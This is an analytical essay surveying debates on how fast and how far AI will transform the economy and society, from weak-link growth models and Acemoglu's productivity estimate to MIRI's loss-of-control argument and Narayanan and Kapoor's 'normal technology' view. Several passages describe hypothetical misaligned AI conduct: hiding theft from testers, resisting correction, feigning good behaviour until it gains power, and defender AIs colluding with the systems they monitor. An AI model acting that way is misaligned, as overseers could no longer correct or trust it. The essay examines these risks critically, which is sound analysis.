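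### The tasks that hold back the rest

Economists mostly doubt the assumption of full automation. Suppose a job has ten tasks that each take a person an hour. If machines do five of them instantly and for free, a worker can finish twice as many jobs. If machines do nine, the worker can finish ten times as many. The limit on output disappears only when machines do all ten. Growth economists call the remaining tasks weak links.

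Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In the journal version, Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody has become 100 million times more productive. He concludes that growth can't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

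Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build this idea into a model based on American economic history. They find that machines' productivity at individual tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. Automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists. Steady automation has therefore been compatible with steady growth, and Jones and Tonetti see no growth explosion in the data so far.

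Their forecasts depend heavily on how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their paper's forecasts that output will be 4% higher by 2040 and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth instead reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blogger's response to the paper, argues that even this is too slow and predicts at least 30%, on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

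Believers in rapid change reply that when one task becomes a bottleneck for everything else, companies will pay a great deal for a machine that can do it. Many of the likely bottlenecks are physical, and MacAskill and Moorhouse expect abundant AI research to produce capable robots, which could then build more robots and factories. They concede that current general-purpose robots are very clumsy.

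They also argue that average progress can be high even if some fields stand still. This is a weaker reply, because a field's contribution to the economy can shrink as it improves. Farming provided a large share of American jobs in 1900, but it became so productive that it now makes up under 1% of national output. Great progress in mathematics might add just as little to output if drug trials and construction still limit how fast the economy can grow.

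80,000 Hours offers a better answer by suggesting that output may be the wrong measure. New weapons, new medicines and a large population of artificial workers could transform how people live without an explosion in GDP, so the size condition doesn't depend on 30% growth. The weak-link objection still makes it much harder to believe that the change must be sudden, and it leaves open whether machines will take over the last few tasks in ten years or a hundred.

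Jones himself writes that AI "will likely be the most transformative technology of the modern era". He adds that weak links may delay AI's benefits while making its risks arrive sooner. Raising output requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, but a saboteur only has to break one, for example by using an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

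### Systems more capable than the people in charge

The best-known argument for concern is that people may lose control of AI systems more capable than themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *The Problem* that nothing makes AI progress stop at the human level, and that systems that can complete long, difficult projects will have to behave as though they have goals. The chess program Stockfish already does this in a narrow way. It works towards winning whatever its opponent does, and changes its plans as needed.

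According to MIRI, developers can't reliably choose what goals an AI system will have. Engineers build a modern system by adjusting a huge network of numbers until its behaviour scores well in training, not by writing it line by line. Nobody can yet inspect the result well enough to know what it will pursue in new circumstances. For almost any long-term goal, a system is more likely to succeed if it stays switched on, keeps the same goal and has plenty of resources. A very capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have reason to prevent people from correcting it. MIRI compares humanity's position to that of crabgrass on a construction site, which builders clear without hating it.

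Ordinary testing may not reveal the problem. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, published on Cold Takes, Karnofsky imagines a company whose AI systems sometimes steal money to meet their targets. The company trains them not to, and recorded thefts fall almost to zero. The systems may have become honest, or they may have learned to steal only when nobody will notice, and recorded thefts would fall in either case. He calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who passed drug tests while doping. Even a system that really behaves well under supervision might behave differently once it had the power to take over, and nobody can safely test for that.

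MIRI's argument gives a stronger reason not to take safety for granted than to expect extinction. MIRI expects AI to spend little time near the human level, as happened in Go, where programs went from losing to professionals to beating the best of them within about a year. But in chess, a program first beat a person in a tournament in 1967, and it took another thirty years for one to beat the world champion. Several years with roughly human-level AI would give researchers a chance to study its faults and to use it for safety research. Researchers can also learn from tests that don't exactly match the dangerous situation, as car makers learn a lot from crashes in a laboratory. The chance that most of these lessons will fail when they are needed is reason enough for concern, but one would have to believe that they will fail to be confident of catastrophe.

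### Obedient machines and slow institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that more depends on AI than whether it obeys. They ask readers to imagine the developments of the century after 1925 packed into ten years. The Manhattan Project starts in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a deadline of even 24 hours would have led to a very different and much riskier course.

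If technology advanced ten times faster, people would have less time to respond to each change, because they can't learn or deliberate ten times faster and institutions run on fixed schedules. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a key American meeting on authorizing Pfizer's vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

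Even an obedient AI could be dangerous, because it would serve whoever controls it. Carlini gives the example of surveillance, which has always needed staff, some of whom might refuse the work or tell a newspaper about it. A government that could replace them with AI would no longer depend on their consent. MacAskill and Moorhouse's main worries include a takeover by the people who control superintelligence, new weapons, and the question of what rights digital beings should have.

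AI advisers could help people decide faster, but MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some decisions can't wait for them. Rivals might agree to share power while none of them knows who will win, but the winner would have much less reason to agree afterwards. Their suggestions for work today include spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries, and removing rules that make it hard for governments to use advanced AI.

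This argument depends on rapid change more than the argument about control does. If weak links spread the change over eighty years, legislatures and courts will have time to make mistakes and correct them. But a single uncontrollable system could still cause a disaster even if the economy grows slowly.

The case for concern now also requires that people can change the outcome by acting now, and the support for this is rather thin. 80,000 Hours argues that people can influence AI because people choose to build it. It also argues that the work is neglected, estimating that a few thousand people focus on the most serious risks, about as many as one large conservation charity employs. But a shortage of workers makes each additional one more valuable only if there is useful work for them to do. Spreading out data centres is a concrete proposal, but nobody has shown that its effects would last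 through a decade as turbulent as the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

### Reasoning from ignorance

The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) that nobody can predict the effects of AI, just as nobody predicted those of printing when it began. He recommended "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is unlikely and that extinction is a distant possibility like all the others. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

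Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that it is a fallacy to conclude that everything will be fine from the fact that nobody knows what will happen. If astronomers spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth, he argued, nobody would know what to expect, but that uncertainty wouldn't be reassuring.

He considered several ways to rescue the inference and rejected each. One is to set the base rate at about zero because no major invention has ever killed everyone. But more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, which gives a base rate of about 100%, and choosing between the two comparisons takes further argument. Another is to list a hundred things the aliens could want and give their killing everyone a 1% chance, but the length of the list depends on the writer's imagination. A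 lack of proof also doesn't make the probability zero, as people learned when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between humans.

Alexander was not entirely fair to Cowen, who never argued simply that ignorance means safety. Cowen supported alignment work and had funded some of it. His main reason for going ahead with AI was that the stable world Americans were used to was ending anyway, so holding AI back would bring its own unpredictable dangers, including the loss of America's lead to China. A weakness in Cowen's post is that he also expected AI to do considerably more good than harm, a forecast that is inconsistent with his radical agnosticism.

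If the reply relied on uncertainty alone to justify alarm about AI, the same reasoning would also justify rushing to develop it. One reader of Astral Codex Ten illustrated this with the Vogons, the aliens in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* who demolish the Earth to make way for a bypass. Nobody can disprove that a Vogon fleet is on its way and that rapid AI development is humanity's only hope.

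Alexander complained that the list of alien motives depends on how one divides up the possibilities, but his own rule for total uncertainty has the same fault. He wrote that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Under that rule, there is a 50% chance that AI will kill everyone, a 50% chance that it will leave people alive but permanently powerless, and a 50% chance that it will leave people free. At most one of these can be true, yet their probabilities add up to 150%. MIRI, which agrees with him about the danger, rejects this kind of reasoning with the example of a lottery player who expects either to win or to lose and so puts the chance of winning at 50%.

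Ignorance can't justify a confident estimate of AI risk, whether low or high, so anyone who offers one has to give reasons. That includes MIRI, which claims that most goals an AI could have would be bad for people. Counting possible goals gives only weak evidence about which goals an AI will have unless training picks among them more or less at random, so MIRI has to rely on its separate argument that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goals.

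AI differs from the Vogons in that companies are spending billions of dollars to build systems that exceed human abilities, their systems have been improving, and people have described plausible ways for this to go wrong. Another of Alexander's readers denied that any good science supports predictions of superintelligence. That is a dispute about evidence, and uncertainty can't settle it for either side. But once someone grants a real chance of disaster, uncertainty becomes a reason for care, because they can't rule out the worst cases and may not get to correct a mistake. 80,000 Hours thinks that even a 10% chance of rapid transformation is enough to justify preparing, and dam builders prepare for floods that are much less likely than that.

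### A spectrum of harms

Carlini came to the subject as a sceptic. In 2019 he went to a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss the dangers of GPT-2, an early language model, and argued on Google's behalf that the company's caution was unreasonable. GPT-2 did turn out to be harmless. He later decided that he had been right for the wrong reason, since the model was simply too incompetent to do damage and he had said nothing about its successors. (He wrote this in the week between leaving Google and joining Anthropic, another AI company.)

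He places the risks on a spectrum by how capable AI has to be to cause them. Models already make bad decisions about parole and tenancies. Models not much more capable than those of early 2025 could let criminals research each victim and write each one a convincing fraudulent email, which used to take hours or days of human work per person. Somewhat better models would make mass surveillance practical, and much better ones could put millions of people out of work. Still more capable models could help an individual make a biological weapon, and the most capable could eliminate humanity. He wants people who worry about one part of the spectrum to stop fighting people who worry about another.

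Carlini's argument that AI risks lie on a continuous scale works well against the idea that only the ordinary ones are realistic. A system that helps a lone attacker make a pathogen differs from one that helps a fraudster mainly in how much knowledge it can supply. The argument is weaker for loss of control. In fraud and surveillance, a person intends the harm and AI makes it easier, whereas a takeover requires the system itself to pursue something its makers didn't want, which greater capability doesn't automatically bring about. A continuous scale also doesn't show how far AI will advance, so a person can accept everything Carlini writes about fraud and still find extinction very unlikely.

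### Disagreement about the odds

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, declared in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than a thousand researchers and industry leaders signed it, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their support made the worry much harder to dismiss as a fringe belief. But the statement gave no argument, probability or date, so people who agreed on very little else could sign it.

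The sentence allowed for a wide range of estimates of the danger. Hinton's figures come from quotations in MIRI's document, and 80,000 Hours reports the survey and the forecasting tournament.

| Whose estimate | What it covers | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | Extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | Over 90% |
| Scott Alexander | Extinction caused by AI | 33% |
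| Geoffrey Hinton | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years | 10%; in April 2024 he put the existential threat at over 50% |
| Median of 2,778 AI researchers | Extinction or a comparable disaster | At least 5% |
| AI specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |

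The rows cover different events and periods, so they aren't strictly comparable, but those differences can't explain a gap between 0.38% and 90%. Disagreement about whether powerful AI is coming can't explain it either. In the tournament, the specialists and the superforecasters both put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

People who accept the whole premise can therefore want very different things. MIRI thinks current methods, or anything like them, can't make superintelligence safe, and wants a worldwide ban on building it until scientists agree that they can make it safe. MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry about an AI takeover, but they want governments to prepare for a much wider range of problems, many of which would remain even if alignment succeeded. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3%, a ban might do more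 harm than good, since it would delay the medicines and wealth that make AI worth building.

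## The view that AI's effects will be modest or slow

Nearly everyone who rejects the impact claim still expects AI to have some effect. Some economists calculate that it will add very little to output over the next ten years. Others expect it to matter as much as electricity did, but only over several decades. Still others think AI's abilities are partly an illusion, or that language models are the wrong way to build human-level intelligence. Sceptical articles tend to treat these views as one, even though a technology whose abilities were an illusion could hardly matter as much as electricity did.

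### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in April 2024, estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. TFP is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, so it rises when people find better ways of working, but not when they only work longer or buy more machines.

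Acemoglu relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that a small improvement in one task benefits the whole economy in proportion to that task's share of GDP. If a task accounts for 1% of GDP and becomes 20% cheaper, the economy gains about 0.2%. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, set out his calculation as a product of four numbers:

TFP gain over ten years = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks where AI is worth using × labour cost saved × labour's share of costs

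With Acemoglu's figures, this is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.007

A task is exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes, and an earlier study estimated that such tasks make up 19.9% of GDP. The 23% comes from research on computer vision, which found that automation would save American firms money on only that share of the vision tasks AI could do. Multiplying the two gives 4.6% of the economy. The 27% is the average from two experiments. ChatGPT made professionals 40% more productive in one, and an AI assistant made customer-service staff 14% more productive in the other. The calculation includes the last figure because AI reduces spending on wages but not on other costs, such as office rent.

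The result is a gain of about 0.7% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu then lowers it to under 0.55%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Many other tasks depend on context and have no objective measure of success to learn from. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) warned readers not to mistake the ten-year figure for an annual one, and added that 0.71 percentage points every year would be a plausible estimate.

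Aghion and Bunel get almost exactly that number. They keep Acemoglu's formula and his figure for labour's share but change the other three inputs.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ten-year gain if only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 19.9% | 60% | 2.1% |
| Share of those tasks where AI is worth using | 23% | 50% | 1.5% |
| Labour cost saved | 27% | 40% | 1.0% |
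| All three | | | 6.8% |

A gain of 6.8% over ten years is 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The change in exposure affects the result most but has the weakest support. The 60% figure comes from a study of the abilities jobs require instead of their tasks, and studies closer to Acemoglu's method get about 19%.

Aghion and Bunel have a much better case on profitability. The 23% share reflects computing costs at the time of the study, but Acemoglu applies it to a whole decade. If costs keep falling by 22% a year, as they recently have, the share rises to about 50% within ten years. On labour savings, Aghion and Bunel include an experiment in which programmers became 56% more productive, which Acemoglu left out because its task was so narrow. They also note that the gain in customer service grew from 14% in the first month to about 25% after three.

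Other economists using the same framework mostly get estimates between these two. *Miracle or Myth*, an OECD working paper, accounts for how widely AI is likely to be adopted and estimates that it will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points to annual TFP growth. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing the methods, reports that Anthropic estimated 0.7 to 1.8 points using data on how people use its model, Claude. Anthropic has an interest in a high estimate, but its method uses evidence of what people do with AI, which Acemoglu didn't have.

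Estimates of AI's economic effect differ by trillions of dollars. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add up to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity in countries such as the United States. According to Conversable Economist's *AI and Future Growth* (2026), that would make the American economy more than $4 trillion larger after ten years. Haskel and Corrado put Acemoglu's estimate at 0.12 points on the same measure, or roughly $400 billion.

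Even the high estimates of AI's effect are similar to the gains from past technological booms. Aghion and Bunel calculate that electricity added 1.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth in Europe in the 1920s, and that information technology added 0.8 points in the United States around 2000. Gains of this size are far below the 30% annual growth that Erdil and Besiroglu's models allow.

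The formula couldn't produce such growth even if AI did every task in the economy at no cost. The first three inputs would then all be 1, and the formula would give a gain of 57% over ten years, or less than 5% a year. Hulten's theorem applies to small changes, and the calculation doesn't allow for the economy investing its extra output in more machines and research. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate leaves out AI's contribution to new ideas. These calculations are therefore good evidence about how AI with roughly 2024's abilities would affect output, but they can't show whether far more capable AI will arrive.

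They also leave out gains that arrive after a machine takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti point out that a firm switches from workers to machines when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. If machines took over Acemoglu's 4.6% of the economy completely and then kept improving 3 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in the past, a rough calculation suggests that this alone would add about 0.14 points to annual growth. That is twice his estimate, and the gains would continue after ten years.

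Acemoglu has hardly changed his mind. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) still gives his estimate as roughly 0.55% over the decade. *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports him saying that widespread automation won't come in the next few years, contrary to predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked whether AI could make ageing countries more competitive, he gave a threshold for a large effect of about 40% of a typical worker's tasks, according to The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024). That is almost nine times the 4.6% in his calculation.

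Despite his low estimate of AI's economic effect, Acemoglu believes that AI could go well or badly and that people can influence which. In *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Me, Myself, and AI*, he argues that technology has no fixed destiny and that current incentives push AI towards automation and centralised control, when it could help workers do new things. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) notes that Acemoglu also allows for new AI tasks with "negative social value". A more persuasive scam, for example, might add to GDP while making people worse off.

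### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will come slowly. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies and expect AI to transform the economy and society too, so the essay doesn't support the claim that AI won't matter much, though its title is easy to misread that way. They reject only the idea that this transformation will happen quickly and the picture of AI as a separate species, acting on its own and beyond human control.

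Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay, divides the path from research to economic effects into four stages, each with its own speed limits.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation in products | A code editor with AI | Studies of how much it helps professionals | Systems that can do a task can't yet do it reliably |
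| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | People have to learn new habits and avoid new dangers |
| Adaptation | Highly personalised software | Economic indicators | Firms, laws and social norms have to change |

Progress at one stage is poor evidence of progress at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but lawyers' daily work isn't answering exam questions. Drafting a good legal filing takes judgement that no simple test can measure.

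The need to reorganize factories delayed the gains from electricity for decades. Early factories drove all their machines from one central shaft, and owners who only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor gained very little. The large gains came nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first power station opened, once each machine had its own small motor and owners could rearrange the whole factory as a production line.

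However, the comparison doesn't establish when AI's forty years began. Aghion and Bunel use the same history with a lag of about thirty years. They count from the 1990s, when machine learning became the main approach to AI, and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s.

Narayanan and Kapoor have more direct evidence from uses where mistakes have serious consequences. They had earlier listed about fifty applications that make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour or circumstances, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used modern ones such as transformers, the design behind today's language models.

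Safety was a major reason. Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests. In use, it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect an infection, so the tool had partly learned to predict what doctors already knew. Such errors are much easier to spot in simple models.

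The same limit on learning slowed the development of driverless cars. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, could learn chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a practice game does no harm. Developers of driverless cars needed over twenty years for a similar cycle of practice and improvement because each round had to be safe enough for public roads. In many other fields, the knowledge an AI would need isn't written down, and each organisation might have to teach it separately.

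Even a capable system may not replace the people who do the work. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because AI would clearly outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan says that doesn't seem to be explained by anything radiologists are known to do better than AI, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If he's right, Acemoglu's method of adding up savings task by task may produce estimates that are too high or too low.

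### Cautious hospitals and bold users

The AI Futures Project, a group that expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within two to ten years, answered the essay in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group thinks Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. A hospital that wants a sepsis predictor needs meetings, a large budget and staff training, while a doctor who wants a second opinion only has to type the case into ChatGPT. The reply cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

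These figures show that high-stakes professions aren't keeping AI out. But they measure how many people use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that hours of use matter more. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The Project replies that a brief use can matter a great deal, for example if a government official asks a chatbot how to set tariffs. It also cites a study in which AI made programmers slower, and argues that if AI spreads this fast when it hurts productivity, it will spread even faster when it helps. That may be true, but the study equally supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people can adopt a technology widely without getting much out of it.

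A stronger argument from the AI Futures Project is that its forecast depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces adopting AI, and hardly at all on hospitals. AI companies face little regulation and know their own systems very well. If they used AI to speed up AI research, they could build extremely capable systems while courts were still using statistical methods from the 1980s.

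Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate part of this argument. They say AI developers already rely heavily on AI, so the share of research that AI does will probably rise gradually rather than in a sudden takeoff. They also think benefits and risks come mostly from deploying AI, so faster research needn't mean faster effects. The Project agrees that the change will be continuous, but says continuous change can still be dangerously fast.

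More seriously, the essay leaves out military AI, on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs separate study. An army that fears losing a war may accept risks that no hospital would. Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow diffusion is therefore convincing for medicine, law and much of ordinary business, but weak for the areas where the Project expects trouble to start.

The two sides also disagree about how long AI will need to learn from the real world. The Project says that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so driverless cars must have taken twenty years because current AI learns inefficiently from data, and this could improve. One reader, who agreed with the Project overall, doubted the example because evolution may have already given people much of the skill. Learner motorcyclists, for instance, steer into a bend by turning the handlebars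 the opposite way, though nobody teaches them to and most don't notice. Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor haven't shown that AI will always need so much practice, and an AI that needed less could spread through dangerous work much sooner.

### Intelligence, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor think the word "intelligence" confuses the debate, and that people should instead ask about power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and knowledge. On this view, AI is another tool that adds to human power.

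Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. More capable AI systems gain more power, and then people lose control of them. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they want to block the first step by limiting what systems can do in the world. Most people who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can block that step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals.

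Blocking the first step is easier if AI can't outwit its overseers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to surpass people who have AI assistance in relatively few real tasks. Chess is an exception because it rewards fast calculation. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. These predictions are specific, but the one about persuasion would be hard to refute, because Narayanan and Kapoor discount an experiment in which AI persuaded people to give a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway.

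The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level. Forecasting itself has improved since the 1980s, when researchers started to identify unusually good forecasters, and someone writing in 1980 might have taken professional pundits for the limit. The Project also answers the complaint that intelligence is too vague to compare. Size is vague in the same way, because a snake can be longer than a person and much thinner, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. This is a good reply to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. It doesn't refute the distinction between capability and power, since a jet can't take off until people fuel it. (A jet doesn't try to talk anyone into fuelling it, however, and a very capable AI might.)

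Narayanan and Kapoor recommend keeping people in control of AI through methods that engineers already use. Operators can audit a system before using it, monitor it while it runs, install automatic cut-offs, give it only the access it needs, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a growing part of people's jobs, much as factory workers went from making things by hand to running machines. They also expect the market to help, because a badly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth buying. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would be shut down and redesigned long before anyone trusted it with something important.

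The Project doubts that companies are so careful. Two days before its writers began their reply, the social network X released an update of its chatbot, Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it questions. A system might also behave well in minor jobs because it expects to gain more power later. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's insides and use other AI systems to catch the deception.

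The AI Futures Project agrees that control is useful while AI is near human level, and that it might work indefinitely if AI never got much further. But it compares using control against far more capable systems to using a good password against Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Spy agencies also check that their own staff aren't working for the enemy, and the Project thinks alignment does the equivalent job for AI.

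Much of the dispute about control therefore turns on how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will keep growing, so they can't settle the dispute by expecting AI to stay weak. They rely on people using AI assistance to keep up with AI, which works only if the assistants are trustworthy. The Project argues that if the defenders' AI is also misaligned, it could make a deal with the AI it is supposed to defend against.

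### Resilience as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore recommend a policy of resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and keep working. They would put most defences outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish marketing from fraud, but an email filter can catch a suspicious message and a browser can block a fake website. Similarly, they would fight bioterrorism by controlling access to dangerous materials and equipment.

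Many of their proposals would help however capable AI becomes. They want governments to protect the free press and whistleblowers, hire more technical experts, require developers to be more transparent and set up early warning systems. They also recommend encouraging competition and the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They admit this could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

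"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means restricting powerful AI to a few organisations through licences, export controls or bans on open models. It argues that such rules are very hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few systems. A single flaw could then affect all users at once, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

The Project supports many of these measures and calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". It isn't convinced that spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a crisis. It draws a comparison with finance, where governments can cut off a terrorist group's money more easily if there are a few large banks than if there are thousands of cryptocurrencies.

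The two sides also disagree about how much weight to give the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, because its true probability may be zero and research could show that it is. Further measurements settled a similar question about an asteroid that astronomers, early in 2025, gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor take other risks seriously, such as the loss of trust in society, without any precise model of them. That is a fair objection to the label, but it doesn't help governments estimate the risk of catastrophe.

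### "AI" as a marketing term

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are more dismissive. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing term for products that have little in common, such as software for scoring loan applicants, recognising faces and producing text. The shared name makes success with one product look like progress on all of them, and encourages people to imagine a mind behind the software. Bender and Hanna would rather talk about automation, and ask what each product automates and who benefits.

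Bender had already argued that language models don't understand what they produce. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and Alexander Koller imagined two people on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and starts answering in one person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks. Bender thinks people who find meaning in a chatbot's text supply that meaning themselves.

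The complaint about the name is largely fair. Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to distinguish between kinds of AI, but Narayanan predicts that generative AI will become part of most knowledge work, as the internet has. Like "electricity," which covers both lightning and doorbells, "AI" is too vague a label for people to judge from it how much the products can do.

The argument about understanding has a similar limit. Bender's argument counts against the impact claim only if lack of understanding makes systems fail at useful work, and a computer program written by a language model can work even if the model didn't understand the request. The octopus story does imply that a system trained on text alone will fail at problems unlike any in its training text. People can test that prediction task by task, and success at a growing range of new tasks would undermine it even if Bender were right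 about meaning.

### Language models as the wrong route

Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus make the narrower claim that human-level AI is possible but larger language models alone won't be enough to reach it.

LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, argues that predicting the next word gives a system a poor grasp of the physical world and little ability to plan. Young children learn how objects behave by watching and touching them, long before they can read. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), LeCun proposed systems that learn to predict in outline what will happen next in the world and use those predictions to choose their actions.

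He has also given a mathematical reason for doubting language models. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irreversibly off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is

(1 − e)^n

If a language model gets one token in a thousand wrong and can't recover from a mistake, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being right, and one of 5,000 tokens has less than a 1% chance. If the model notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, the chances rise to about 90% and 61%. The argument therefore shows that long tasks require error correction, but not that language models are incapable of it.

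Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable in situations unlike their training data. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he called for hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and symbols, as in ordinary computer programs. His article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) came out a year before GPT-4, and critics often cite it as a failed forecast. Marcus replies that newer models still make things up and make elementary reasoning errors.

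If LeCun and Marcus are right, the impact claim may still come true, but later than AI companies expect. Both believe a better approach exists, and LeCun has been trying to build it. The delay would depend on how quickly researchers changed direction, and Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect a long one. AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and they neglected neural networks for decades before the current boom. A study of over a billion citations also found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

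The delay could also be short or not happen at all. The chips and researchers that companies have gathered to build language models would be useful for many other approaches. Companies already connect their models to search engines and to tools that run ordinary computer code, which Marcus considers a step towards the hybrids he recommended. If systems like these reached human level, AI could still transform the world on the schedule he and LeCun doubted, even if they were right that language models alone weren't enough.

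## The view that it is too early to act

In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known argument for leaving dangerous AI to later generations. An interviewer asked him about warnings from people such as Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking that AI might wipe out humanity. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng replied that he didn't work on the problem for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars.

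Ng had an argument for the remark, though people usually retell it as a joke. He supposed that in a few hundred years people might have settled Mars and might be dying there from overcrowding and pollution. He granted that this would be a pressing problem, and asked on his critics' behalf how anyone could not care about those deaths. He answered that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". He said AI might likewise turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that was too far away for him to know how to do anything useful about it.

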